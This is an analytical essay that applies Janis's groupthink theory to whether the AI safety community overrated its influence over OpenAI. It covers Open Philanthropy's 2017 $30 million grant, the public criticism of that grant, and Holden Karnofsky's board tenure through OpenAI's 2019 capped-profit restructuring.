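# Did the AI safety community overrate its influence over OpenAI? From the 2017 grant to the 2023 board crisis

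## What an illusion of invulnerability is, and how to test for one

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and until a restructuring in 2025 the nonprofit's directors legally controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. From 2017 to 2023 some of those directors belonged to or had ties to the AI safety community, which is made up of researchers, funders and organisations whose main aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The community got its first board seat with a $30 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2023 a board majority that included two directors with ties to the community fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and those two directors left the board.

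The community may have overrated its power all along, but an outcome like that can't establish it, because people who judge their own power correctly also lose. To tell, we need to know what the community believed beforehand and on what grounds. Psychologists call one way such beliefs go wrong the "illusion of invulnerability", a term from a famous and much disputed theory of group decisions.

### Janis's theory

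*Groupthink*, the draft of an article that the psychologist Irving Janis published in 1971, asks why able people sometimes make terrible decisions together. Janis studied the records of American foreign-policy disasters and concluded that the members of the groups responsible had wanted so much to agree that they failed to assess the alternatives realistically. He called this "groupthink", a word he chose to echo George Orwell. He published a book on the subject in 1972 and a revised edition in 1982.

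Janis was describing small, cohesive groups whose members work closely together, share values and often face a crisis. Aldag and Fuller explain in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that in the 1982 version of his theory, cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes more likely when the group has little contact with outside opinion, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no methodical procedure for deciding, or its members have similar backgrounds and ideologies. Stress from an outside threat or a recent failure also raises the risk.

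Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink: an illusion of invulnerability, shared rationalisations that explain warnings away, an unquestioned belief in the group's morality, stereotyped views of opponents, pressure on anyone who voices doubt, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest of the group.

The illusion of invulnerability is the first symptom on his list. Most or all of the members share it. It reassures them about obvious dangers, makes them over-optimistic and ready to take extraordinary risks, and leads them to ignore clear warnings. An overestimate of influence therefore qualifies only if the group shares it and it changes how the group treats risk. A director who overrates the importance of her board seat but takes no risks because of it is mistaken without showing the symptom.

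Janis's best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had accepted the CIA's plan on the mistaken assumption that the United States could keep its part in the invasion secret. Janis writes that they went on believing this after news of the plan had begun to leak, and did not consider how the world would react if the secret came out. They also wrongly supposed that obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that the small exile brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and that he was not clever enough to put down uprisings in support of the brigade.

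Some officials had doubts. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected in a memorandum to the president and to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, but said little at the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took Schlesinger aside and told him not to push his objections any further. Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group.

Two of Janis's other examples involve a mood and a joke more than a plan. Bill Moyers, an aide to President Johnson during the escalation in Vietnam, recalled an unspoken confidence that "when the chips were really down, the other people would fold". Admiral Kimmel, the commander at Pearl Harbor, laughed when his intelligence chief reported losing radio contact with the Japanese carriers, which were then sailing towards him. In all these cases the group knew its own forces well enough but misjudged what other people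 would do.

Documents and memoirs that became available later suggest that Kennedy weighed his options on the Bay of Pigs mainly by how much each would hurt him politically, and that a wish for harmony among his advisers mattered less than Janis thought. A leader can knowingly take a bad risk because the alternative looks worse for him.

### How well the theory has held up

The groupthink model has not held up very well as a whole, though parts of it have survived. Aldag and Fuller found that no study had tested the full model and that no study's results agreed with all of it. Most of the support came from case studies in which researchers started with a fiasco and looked back for symptoms, without comparing good decisions with bad ones.

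*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink. Groups whose leaders pressed their own view tended to consider fewer options and use less information, much as Janis predicted. Cohesion, which Janis thought central, predicted little. A 1992 study by Tetlock and colleagues, which Esser considers the most rigorous of the historical studies, compared ten government decisions and found much the same. Groupthink was associated with faults of structure and procedure, but hardly with cohesion.

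Reviewers of the research on groupthink differ more in tone than in substance. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed". Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory and valued it for the ideas it had stimulated. Aldag, in an article written after the Covid pandemic, compared groupthink to the chupacabra, a monster of recent folklore that people blame for everything from dead livestock to failed crops.

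The evidence on the illusion of invulnerability itself is thin and mixed. Esser reports that in experiments by Turner and colleagues, cohesive groups were more confident in their decisions and saw less risk in them than other groups did, which fits the theory. But in a 1986 study by Moorhead and Montanari, groups with little outside contact felt more vulnerable, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

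Analysts of the same historical case disagree too. Two studies of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, relied mainly on the same presidential commission's report. One found all eight symptoms, while the other, by Esser himself, found five, which did not include invulnerability. The symptoms are hard to identify partly because most of them are private beliefs, which outsiders cannot see. Asking the members is better in principle, but the questionnaires are poor. On one commercial questionnaire, the scales for the separate symptoms scored between .02 and .46 on a measure of internal consistency where 1 is perfect.

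Janis's theory describes a group that becomes more united under threat. The political scientist Paul 't Hart, who studied the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, later described a second pattern, "collective overoptimism", in which a group pursues a chance of great success with too much confidence. A grant to a young laboratory like OpenAI looks more like an opportunity than a crisis, so the absence of a crisis in 2017 would not by itself rule out overconfidence among the people who made it.

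In a 1989 book, which Aldag and Fuller quote, Janis also wrote that a diagnosis of groupthink requires practically all of its symptoms, along with the conditions that produce it and the defects that follow from it. By that standard, even a clear illusion of invulnerability about OpenAI would not by itself amount to groupthink, and finding one would not show what caused it.

### Telling the symptom from its look-alikes

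A long shot that fails can look exactly like overconfidence. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", published before it funded OpenAI, Open Philanthropy said it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail", so long as the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 10% chance of doing $20 million of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.1 × $20 million, or $2 million, which is twice its cost. The grant is a good one ex ante, judged by what the funder knew at the time, even though nine times in ten it looks like a waste ex post, judged by how it turned out.

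Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, made the same point at a research event it held in San Francisco in June 2017, three months after the OpenAI grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017). He compared the approach to venture capital, where an investor can make ten bets and accept that most will fail.

Such statements are only limited evidence against an illusion, because a funder can accept that most grants fail and still be too confident about a particular one. The calculation above also assumes that a failed grant does no harm, which is a safer assumption for a malaria study than for a laboratory trying to build a powerful and possibly dangerous technology.

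Individuals can also be overconfident on their own. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, described people who expect to succeed with a probability "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She argued that people feel this way about a game of chance when it involves choice, competition, familiarity or personal involvement, as games of skill do. In one of her experiments, described by Clark and Wohl (2021), some participants received a lottery ticket in pieces over several days and others received it all at once. Langer then offered to exchange it for a ticket in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had received their ticket in pieces, 64% kept it, compared with 32% of the others.

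The effect may be weaker than its fame suggests. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) count more than 5,000 citations of Langer's paper, but *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites four experiments from 1995 that all failed to reproduce such findings. The comparison with a board member is also loose, because Langer's subjects had no influence over the draw, whereas a director has a vote. Years of effort might make a board seat feel more powerful than it is, but that would be an individual error, which can persist without a group.

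Everyone who now judges these decisions knows how they ended, so observers are also prone to error through hindsight bias. This is the tendency to see an outcome, once it has happened, as more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began to study it experimentally in 1975. *Postdiction*, a review of how people revise their perceptions and memories after the fact, gives the example of President Nixon's visit to China, after which people overestimated how well they had predicted its result.

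*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a recent experiment in which participants put the probability of the actual outcome at about 61% in hindsight and about 50% in foresight. People who already knew the outcome lowered their estimates by almost ten points when the researchers asked them for a foresight judgement. Deliberately asking how likely the outcome looked beforehand therefore seems to reduce the bias, at least in a laboratory.

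Hindsight distorts how people judge a group's conduct, as well as its odds. Aldag and Fuller cite experiments in which people who were told that a group had performed badly were more likely to report faults in its discussions, such as an unwillingness to hear other members' views. Anyone who looks for groupthink knowing that the 2023 firing failed could make the same mistake.

Four questions help to keep these things apart. They work best on documents from before the outcome.

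1. Did the people state more confidence than their evidence allowed? The best evidence is a probability, or some other definite forecast, set beside the reasons for it. Low odds openly given point to a gamble. A general hope of having influence tells little either way.
2. Did they know of warnings and discount them? Kimmel knew that the carriers were missing. A person whom nobody told is uninformed, which is a different problem, and a person who weighed a warning and went ahead for a stated reason may be wrong without being under an illusion.
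3. Did they prepare for failure? Janis counted missing contingency plans among the results of groupthink, since members who expect success see no need for them. Haste, secrecy or a shortage of staff can leave the same gap.
4. Did the members all hold the belief, without dissent? Silence at a meeting is weak proof of agreement, as Schlesinger's memorandum shows, so private letters and messages matter more than minutes. An open quarrel about the risk counts against the symptom.

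These signs are not equally strong evidence. When people are more confident than the evidence justifies and brush aside warnings they know about, it is hard to explain as anything but an illusion. A missing plan is easy to explain in other ways, and two of the researchers who studied the Challenger launch conceded that defects of this sort might fit any theory of poor decision-making. In their 1986 analysis of a dispute at Kent State University, Hensley and Griffin tried to avoid fooling themselves by requiring at least two examples of each symptom, never using one example for two symptoms, and dropping evidence whose validity another source questioned. The same rules would be useful for studying OpenAI, because most of the witnesses had a stake in the result.

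### Whose belief?

Janis wrote about small groups that meet and make decisions together. The AI safety community has no meeting where its members could vote on what to do about OpenAI. They work for companies, universities, charities and foundations, and they disagree about many things, including whether anyone who worries about AI should help an AI company at all. The community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and EA has no such meeting either.

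Open Philanthropy could make decisions, but according to the Wikipedia article *Open Philanthropy*, a separate body called Good Ventures holds the money and pays it out on Open Philanthropy's recommendations. The relevant group for 2017 is therefore the handful of people who assessed, recommended and approved the grant. Karnofsky is their link to OpenAI's board, where he took the seat that came with the money.

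The directors who acted in November 2023 were yet another group. Karnofsky was no longer among them, they had six more years of evidence about the company, and they were responsible for OpenAI's mission rather than a foundation's portfolio. Some had no particular tie to the safety community. If the 2017 grantmakers were too confident, it doesn't follow that these directors were, or vice versa.

Many people in the wider movement could have believed in the "inside game", the participants' name for trying to make an AI company safer from within, through staff, board seats and good relations. Such a belief can be popular and wrong, and it may also have spared the people who made the decisions some criticism. But Janis's symptom applies to a group that takes a risk together, and most people in the movement had no part in any decision about OpenAI.

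### OpenAI from 2015 to 2017

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with no need to earn a financial return, co-chaired by Altman and Elon Musk. Its backers had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. It received far less than that: tax filings on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page show revenue of $13.8 million in 2016 and $33.2 million in 2017, and OpenAI (2024) put the nonprofit's total receipts at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* describes its 2016 application for tax exemption, in which it disclaimed any plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit firms. An early OpenAI "About" page lists 60 full-time staff. Before Musk gave any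 money, he wrote to Altman in 2015, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical", according to evidence from his later lawsuit quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. He went on to donate $38 million, more than Open Philanthropy would. By 2017 he was at odds with the other founders over how to pay for work on the scale required. According to a later OpenAI timeline, the organisation realised early that year, when Open Philanthropy made its grant, that building the AI it wanted would take billions of dollars for computing alone. Musk left the board in February 2018, sued in 2024 over the turn away from the nonprofit model, and lost before a unanimous jury in May 2026, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

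## The 2017 grant: what Open Philanthropy expected to gain

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017 mainly to gain a say in how the laboratory handled safety. The foundation explained its reasons in a public write-up, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which is the best public evidence of what it believed before anyone knew the outcome. But the write-up is not a candid internal record, since the person who investigated the grant reviewed it but did not write it, and OpenAI's staff read it before publication.

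### The terms and the expected benefits

The grant provided $10 million a year for three years in general support. It was a gift, so the foundation got no equity in OpenAI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its work on safety and governance with one other director, whom Open Philanthropy did not name.

Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", particularly the chance to play a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. The partnership seems to have been Open Philanthropy's idea. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant.

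Two months later, Karnofsky explained some of the background at an event in New York, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell NYC Research Event May 22, 2017* (2017). He said that the good jobs in AI and perhaps half of the interesting work were in industry, and that a foundation can't really pay Google's laboratories to work on safety. It could pay OpenAI, which was "basically an industry non-profit". He was spending time there and thinking about how to change the culture so that AI researchers would find safety as interesting and prestigious as their existing work.

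The foundation wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The organisation also had to be advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. OpenAI and Google's London laboratory, DeepMind, seemed to fit best. A start-up called Vicarious might have fitted too, but the foundation knew too little about it to judge.

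Open Philanthropy expected labs like OpenAI to give people a place to do good safety research, make the subject more respectable, and help shape the policy debate if transformative AI came near. It also expected that by partnering with one of them it would learn about the field, meet leading researchers and be better placed to promote its ideas.

Much of what Open Philanthropy hoped to gain required access more than power. Karnofsky could learn about AI, meet researchers and lend the subject some respectability without winning a vote on the board, so failing to steer OpenAI would have done fairly little to reduce these benefits. But the benefit the foundation singled out, a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, had value only if OpenAI did something it would not have done anyway.

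Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) to the extent that there was promising work to do, for intensive analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. The foundation also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that focused on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The grant was an early and expensive example of the inside game, but the agenda was modest enough that OpenAI's leaders could have agreed to all of it without giving up anything they wanted.

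### Where the foundation was sure and where it hedged

Open Philanthropy was most confident about OpenAI's leadership, which it wrote "appears to be highly value-aligned with us". The two organisations had disagreed when OpenAI launched, because OpenAI promised to distribute AI as broadly as possible and Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had since written that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreements.

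Karnofsky sounded surer in person. At the San Francisco event in June 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he said that OpenAI's founders had "genuinely really good intentions" and were willing to put aside profit opportunities to act on them. He wanted "the shape of this organization to be partly determined by our input", and he described OpenAI as a "sweet spot", a group where "we really feel that we can be influential".

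According to OpenAI's later timeline, the founders agreed that summer that a for-profit was the next step. It would be hindsight to hold that against a judgement made in March. But OpenAI had recognised early that year that it needed billions of dollars, and this is harder to dismiss as hindsight. An organisation that needs billions has to satisfy whoever can provide them, and a foundation paying $10 million a year can't supply that much. Open Philanthropy didn't mention this need in its write-up and may not have known of it.

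Open Philanthropy also hedged its expectations. It thought its starting assumptions and biases probably differed from those of OpenAI's leaders, and wrote that it "won't be surprised if there are disagreements in the future". It found it very hard to predict or plan ten or more years ahead, and used this as one argument for the grant. Working closely with OpenAI would help it react to many possible situations, whereas a particular line of research might address the wrong one.

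The foundation's best-known hedge is that it was willing to invest a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact". In context, this describes its attitude to AI risk as a cause, not a belief that Karnofsky would probably fail to influence OpenAI. The next reason it gave for the size of the grant was that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it thought it "fairly likely" that OpenAI would be an extraordinarily important organisation, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also called close involvement with such a laboratory "likely one of the most effective avenues available to us".

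So the long odds seem to have been mainly about the future of AI. The foundation gave no odds on whether a partner with a board seat could change OpenAI. Its forecast about OpenAI's importance has turned out very well, given how small the laboratory was then. But a funder can correctly predict that an organisation will matter and still misjudge its own influence there, and more people will want to influence the organisation as it becomes more important.

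### What it did not explain

Open Philanthropy did not explain how one director could get his way if the others disagreed. It did not state the size of the board, what powers came with joint oversight of safety, or whether the seat would outlast the grant. After Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed four directors: Karnofsky and three of its founders, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Altman. Karnofsky needed one ally to force a tie and two to win a vote.

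The foundation also did not discuss what it would do if OpenAI changed course, for instance by becoming secretive for commercial reasons or neglecting safety. It did not say whether the second and third payments were conditional.

Open Philanthropy could have gained some leverage from its funding, but it had reasons not to want too much financial leverage. It explained in a footnote that a grantee that gets most of its funding from one source may become dependent on that funder and accountable mainly to it. Others may then hold the funder responsible for what the grantee does, and the funder's advice may have a distorting effect because nobody else's advice balances it. OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue, so the foundation was comfortable with its share. This is sensible as a general policy, but OpenAI's other revenue also meant that a threat to stop funding would worry it less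 than it would worry most of the foundation's other grantees in the field.

Persuasion was the remaining way to influence OpenAI, and the case for the grant makes most sense if it rested on that. OpenAI's leaders shared the foundation's values but started from different assumptions and were unsure how best to reduce risk, so a well-informed colleague might change their minds. But persuasion works best when the other side has little to lose by agreeing. A safety advocate on the board would matter most when safety conflicted with something OpenAI badly wanted, and good relations might not be enough then.

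These gaps have innocent explanations. A foundation would be unlikely to publish a plan for outvoting its new partners in a document that those partners were going to review. Open Philanthropy also warned that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the size of the grant. Karnofsky said in June that whoever proposed a grant had to complete an internal write-up that described success and included some forecasts with probabilities. The foundation published a minority of these forecasts on its grant pages, but none for OpenAI. If a private forecast of Karnofsky's influence exists, it would be better evidence than anything now public.

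The foundation planned to review the grant informally each year and more deeply at the end of the three years, before any renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed the foundation's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and how far the two agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk "and/or" whether the foundation's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

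Those are good questions, but Open Philanthropy could answer them favorably even if it hadn't influenced OpenAI. Changes in its own thinking would count as a result, and it could renew the grant because OpenAI was doing well even if Karnofsky had made no difference. Open Philanthropy could be more exact when its part was easier to observe. It published a review of an earlier AI grant, for a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute. There it asked whether it had taken part in the ways it expected, and could point to an adviser who had sat on the review panel.

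### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal connections. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

This matters because the foundation based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates "in large part" on its technical advisers' opinions, and it also discussed the grant with them. At least two of these advisers worked for OpenAI, and the foundation did not say whether it had set their opinions aside.

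In 2017 few people understood both machine learning and the arguments about its risks, and most of them knew each other. Amodei and Karnofsky had known each other since before OpenAI was founded. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that in 2013 they met together with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked on AI risk for years. Friends inside a laboratory can tell a funder things that no outsider could find out, such as whether the laboratory's leaders talk about safety in private the way they do in public.

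But people tend to think well of the place where they have chosen to work, and it is hard to question a housemate closely about his colleagues' motives. This kind of bias was most likely to affect the belief that OpenAI's leaders shared the foundation's values, and the case for the grant relied heavily on that belief. The forecast that OpenAI would become important was less vulnerable, because an outsider could check it against published research.

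The foundation's way of making decisions did little to correct for this. In Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event December 4, 2017* (2018), Karnofsky said that grants were approved by him and Cari Tuna, who was giving away a fortune with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He described the "minimization of decision makers and veto points" as core to the foundation's philosophy, since bold ideas seldom survive a vote of the whole organisation. That may well be right for most grants, but Karnofsky was going to take the board seat that was part of this one, and the foundation did not report whether he had stepped aside from the decision. It didn't name the grant's investigator either, though Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) named Nick Beckstead as the investigator for its $3.75 million grant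 to MIRI in October 2017.

Karnofsky said in June that the foundation had talked "extensively" with FHI, MIRI and others it considered the most knowledgeable and most concerned, and had laid out the pros and cons to them. He did not say what they had advised about the grant, and he added that consulting them did not automatically make the decision right. These groups belonged to the same small community, but they disagreed on some questions. Christiano wrote that spring that MIRI's researchers thought his own approach to alignment could not work.

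### The critics of April 2017

Public criticism began within days. The blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the laboratory did harm whether or not it was on the path to superintelligence. If it was, it had given DeepMind a close competitor, and competition leads laboratories to cut corners. If it wasn't, it was drawing money and attention away from groups like MIRI that worked on the real problem, and would now take up much of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety. Hoffman had talked to many people in the field, and none would defend OpenAI "as conceived" as their own opinion.

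Christiano, speaking for himself, replied in the comments on Hoffman's post. He argued that adding one more well-intentioned group could help coordination about as easily as harm it, so the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI would be more committed to safety than its rivals. He thought OpenAI's openness had little effect on alignment, and he conceded that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time. He also thought people in effective altruism should support a sensible reading of "open" instead of attacking the original one, which is roughly the reasoning of the inside game.

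In the same thread, the writer Sarah Constantin objected that the foundation had made its largest grant ever to an organisation that employed two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates, and that it had not surveyed the other people and groups in the field. "From the outside, this looks like nepotism," she wrote. She did not object to finding candidates through friends, but thought that some impersonal test should then decide between them.

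Her other argument, which bears more directly on influence, was that a funder that picks the organisation it can best influence will find it hard to account for the results in public, because its good influence happens "behind closed doors". That makes imagined influence hard to detect, for the funder as well as for outsiders, since a director who has argued for something that then happens can easily believe he caused it.

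Elizabeth, who blogs as Aceso Under Glass, answered that the other big players were companies or government bodies and could not accept donations. She thought the foundation made grants to cause as much change as possible, not as prizes in a fair competition. She disclosed that she was a friend of Amodei's and had relied on him for her opinion on AI risk since before he joined OpenAI. Hoffman, a former housemate of Christiano's, said the friendships alone would not have bothered him, but he worried about the implied strategy of giving "lots of money to whoever has the most, in order to influence them".

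Hoffman developed that worry later in April in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He disputed the view that the seat was a bargain because $30 million was only about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. If the money mattered so little to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most likely the foundation's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that anyone deciding where to give money a year later would see that the field's main funder had backed OpenAI and would take this as a judgement that OpenAI was good for safety.

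One reader, whom the others called Kelsey, pointed out that the $1 billion had only been pledged, so $30 million could be a much larger share of what OpenAI could spend. She was right. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes emails showing that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and that Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. The nonprofit eventually received roughly $135 million, and $30 million is about 22% of that.

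Hoffman replied that if the money was significant to OpenAI, the foundation had helped to expand an organisation that he thought was increasing the risk, and if it wasn't, what the foundation had really given was its endorsement. The first half of this argument will convince only people who already agree with him about OpenAI. The second half depends on OpenAI having wanted the endorsement, and Elizabeth saw no evidence of that, since OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. She suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him a board seat for free, and charged for it only to have an excuse for refusing other people. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true and saw no conflict with his own account.

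On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, commenters on *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* argued mainly about MIRI. The year before Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, it had given MIRI $500,000. One commenter thought a grant of that size would have reduced OpenAI to just another group asking for money. Another replied that mathematicians are cheaper than machine learning researchers, so a laboratory like OpenAI could do more with $30 million.

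Hoffman's theory of the price is speculative, but part of it holds up even if OpenAI badly needed the cash. OpenAI would benefit from the foundation's endorsement as soon as the grant was announced, while the foundation would have to earn its influence over years of meetings, with no guarantee of success.

### Applying the four tests

The public evidence suggests that the grant was a deliberate gamble, and that Open Philanthropy had thought harder about why it wanted influence than about how it would use that influence against resistance. That is a weakness in the plan, but it does not amount to an illusion of invulnerability.

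Open Philanthropy's stated confidence is hard to score because it published no probability. Its most confident statement was Karnofsky's feeling that "we can be influential" at OpenAI. He had some grounds for this, since OpenAI had agreed to give him a board seat and had moved closer to the foundation's view on openness. He had weaker evidence that the founders would forgo profit. OpenAI was less than two years old and had had few chances to turn profit down, and some of his evidence probably came from friends who worked there. He was probably too sure about the founders, but he also called the grant a "big risky swing", which suggests he knew it could fail.

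The foundation's record on warnings is better. Hoffman and Constantin wrote after the decision, so the foundation couldn't have ignored their warnings when making it, but Karnofsky said he had discussed similar concerns with FHI and MIRI beforehand. When someone asked him in June whether OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome, he admitted to some concern and explained why he went ahead. He thought it misleading to picture safety research as racing against research that makes AI more powerful, because safety research would become easier as powerful AI came closer, and much of its value in 2017 lay in building a community of researchers. That argument is disputable, but it does address the warning. In New York he had also acknowledged that some of the foundation's bets could make things worse, and said a funder who ruled out all such bets would lose many of its best opportunities.

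If the foundation overrated the board seat, some of its critics and onlookers did too. Hoffman thought the seat let the foundation "do some of the steering" and that Karnofsky's time would probably improve OpenAI. Neither he nor Constantin warned that a lone director might be powerless. One of Hoffman's commenters credited safety-minded staff, "and now Holden on the board", with turning OpenAI away from its original idea of openness, though Karnofsky had barely arrived.

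The weakest part of Open Philanthropy's plan was its preparation for failure. The planned reviews gave the foundation a chance to notice if the partnership was not working, and it could decline to renew the grant. But it published no plan for handling a serious disagreement before the renewal, and withholding money was not much of a threat because it had deliberately avoided making OpenAI dependent on its funding. The foundation may have stayed silent out of tact towards a new partner, so the lack of a published plan is at best weak evidence that it had none.

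Members of the community disagreed about the grant and were arguing about it in public, under their own names, within days. Much less is known about the views of the few people who made the decision. Neither Tuna's opinion nor the advice from MIRI and FHI is public. A foundation with few decision makers also has few people in a position to object.

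## The board seat in use, 2017 to 2021

Holden Karnofsky was a director of OpenAI from spring 2017 until autumn 2021. In that time OpenAI parted with Elon Musk, wrote down its principles, created a company that could take investors' money, made a deal with Microsoft and lost a group of senior staff who founded a competitor. No public evidence shows that any of this would have gone differently without him. His best-documented act as a director was finding his successor. He also seems to have had some influence on what OpenAI's leaders spent time thinking about, though most of the evidence for that comes from him or people close to him.

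### What insiders have said

The most direct description of Karnofsky's work on the board is in an anonymous comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The commenter had reread correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, so was well informed but hardly neutral. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. The commenter didn't know how much anyone could legally disclose, and added that it is hard to establish any board member's counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person.

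Another forum user remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that she couldn't describe them because of a non-disclosure agreement. This is hearsay about unnamed changes, so it adds little evidence.

Karnofsky was more specific at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018. He said Open Philanthropy was encouraging OpenAI to do a lot of technical safety research and to plan for the possibility that it would lead the field and have to decide whom to consult and who should get to use the technology. He added that the foundation had pressed OpenAI to build a team that could think about these questions all the time, and that OpenAI was working on it. By March 2019, OpenAI had about 100 employees in three areas: capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy (OpenAI, 2019).

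The policy team is the most plausible effect of the board seat, because Karnofsky described his request before the outcome was known and OpenAI then did roughly what he had asked. But OpenAI may have wanted such a team anyway. In February 2018 it had already promised to set out the policy areas where it wanted changes. Karnofsky claimed only to have encouraged the idea, which OpenAI's leaders could accept without giving up much.

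Open Philanthropy had planned to review the partnership every year and in more depth after three years, but it seems never to have published an assessment. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* mentions OpenAI only as the recipient of $30 million of the roughly $40 million that the foundation had recommended for AI risk that year. Staff had completed an internal review of the AI grants, and Karnofsky thought the foundation might publish a summary later. His *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* does not mention OpenAI. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022), which covers the year Karnofsky left the board, does not name OpenAI in any of its headings.

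A public assessment of OpenAI's leaders by one of its own directors would have been awkward and perhaps a breach of confidence, so the lack of one doesn't show that the board seat achieved nothing. Karnofsky also doesn't seem to have been boasting. In both of the earlier reviews, he wrote that the foundation was seeing hints of impact in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where results come sooner, but he made no such claim for AI.

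### Musk's exit and the Charter

OpenAI announced in February 2018 that Musk was leaving the board because Tesla's growing focus on AI might create a conflict of interest. It said he would keep donating and advising. Altman gave a different account at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission.

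Karnofsky was a director during this quarrel. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reconstructed from tax filings and old versions of OpenAI's website, lists six directors for 2017: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Chris Clark, OpenAI's first chief operating officer. Karnofsky's position is not public. His foundation worried about a few people controlling powerful AI, which gave it good reason to oppose Musk's terms. But the other founders would have lost control of their laboratory under those terms, so they probably didn't need Karnofsky to persuade them to refuse.

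In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which set out the principles by which it meant to pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself but would also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Campaigners against OpenAI's later restructuring quote this line in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

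The Charter's most striking promise was the "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing if another developer came closer to building AGI safely, and would use its resources to help that developer. The evidence connects the clause with Dario Amodei rather than with the board seat, although a safety advocate on the board would have welcomed it. According to Tech Brew, Amodei's notes show that he argued for it.

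Amodei had also advised Open Philanthropy, so the AI safety community probably shaped the Charter through him. As a board member, Karnofsky may well have supported Amodei, but Amodei already worked at OpenAI before the $30 million grant and didn't owe his position to it.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it had found no existing legal structure that suited it. It therefore created OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment.

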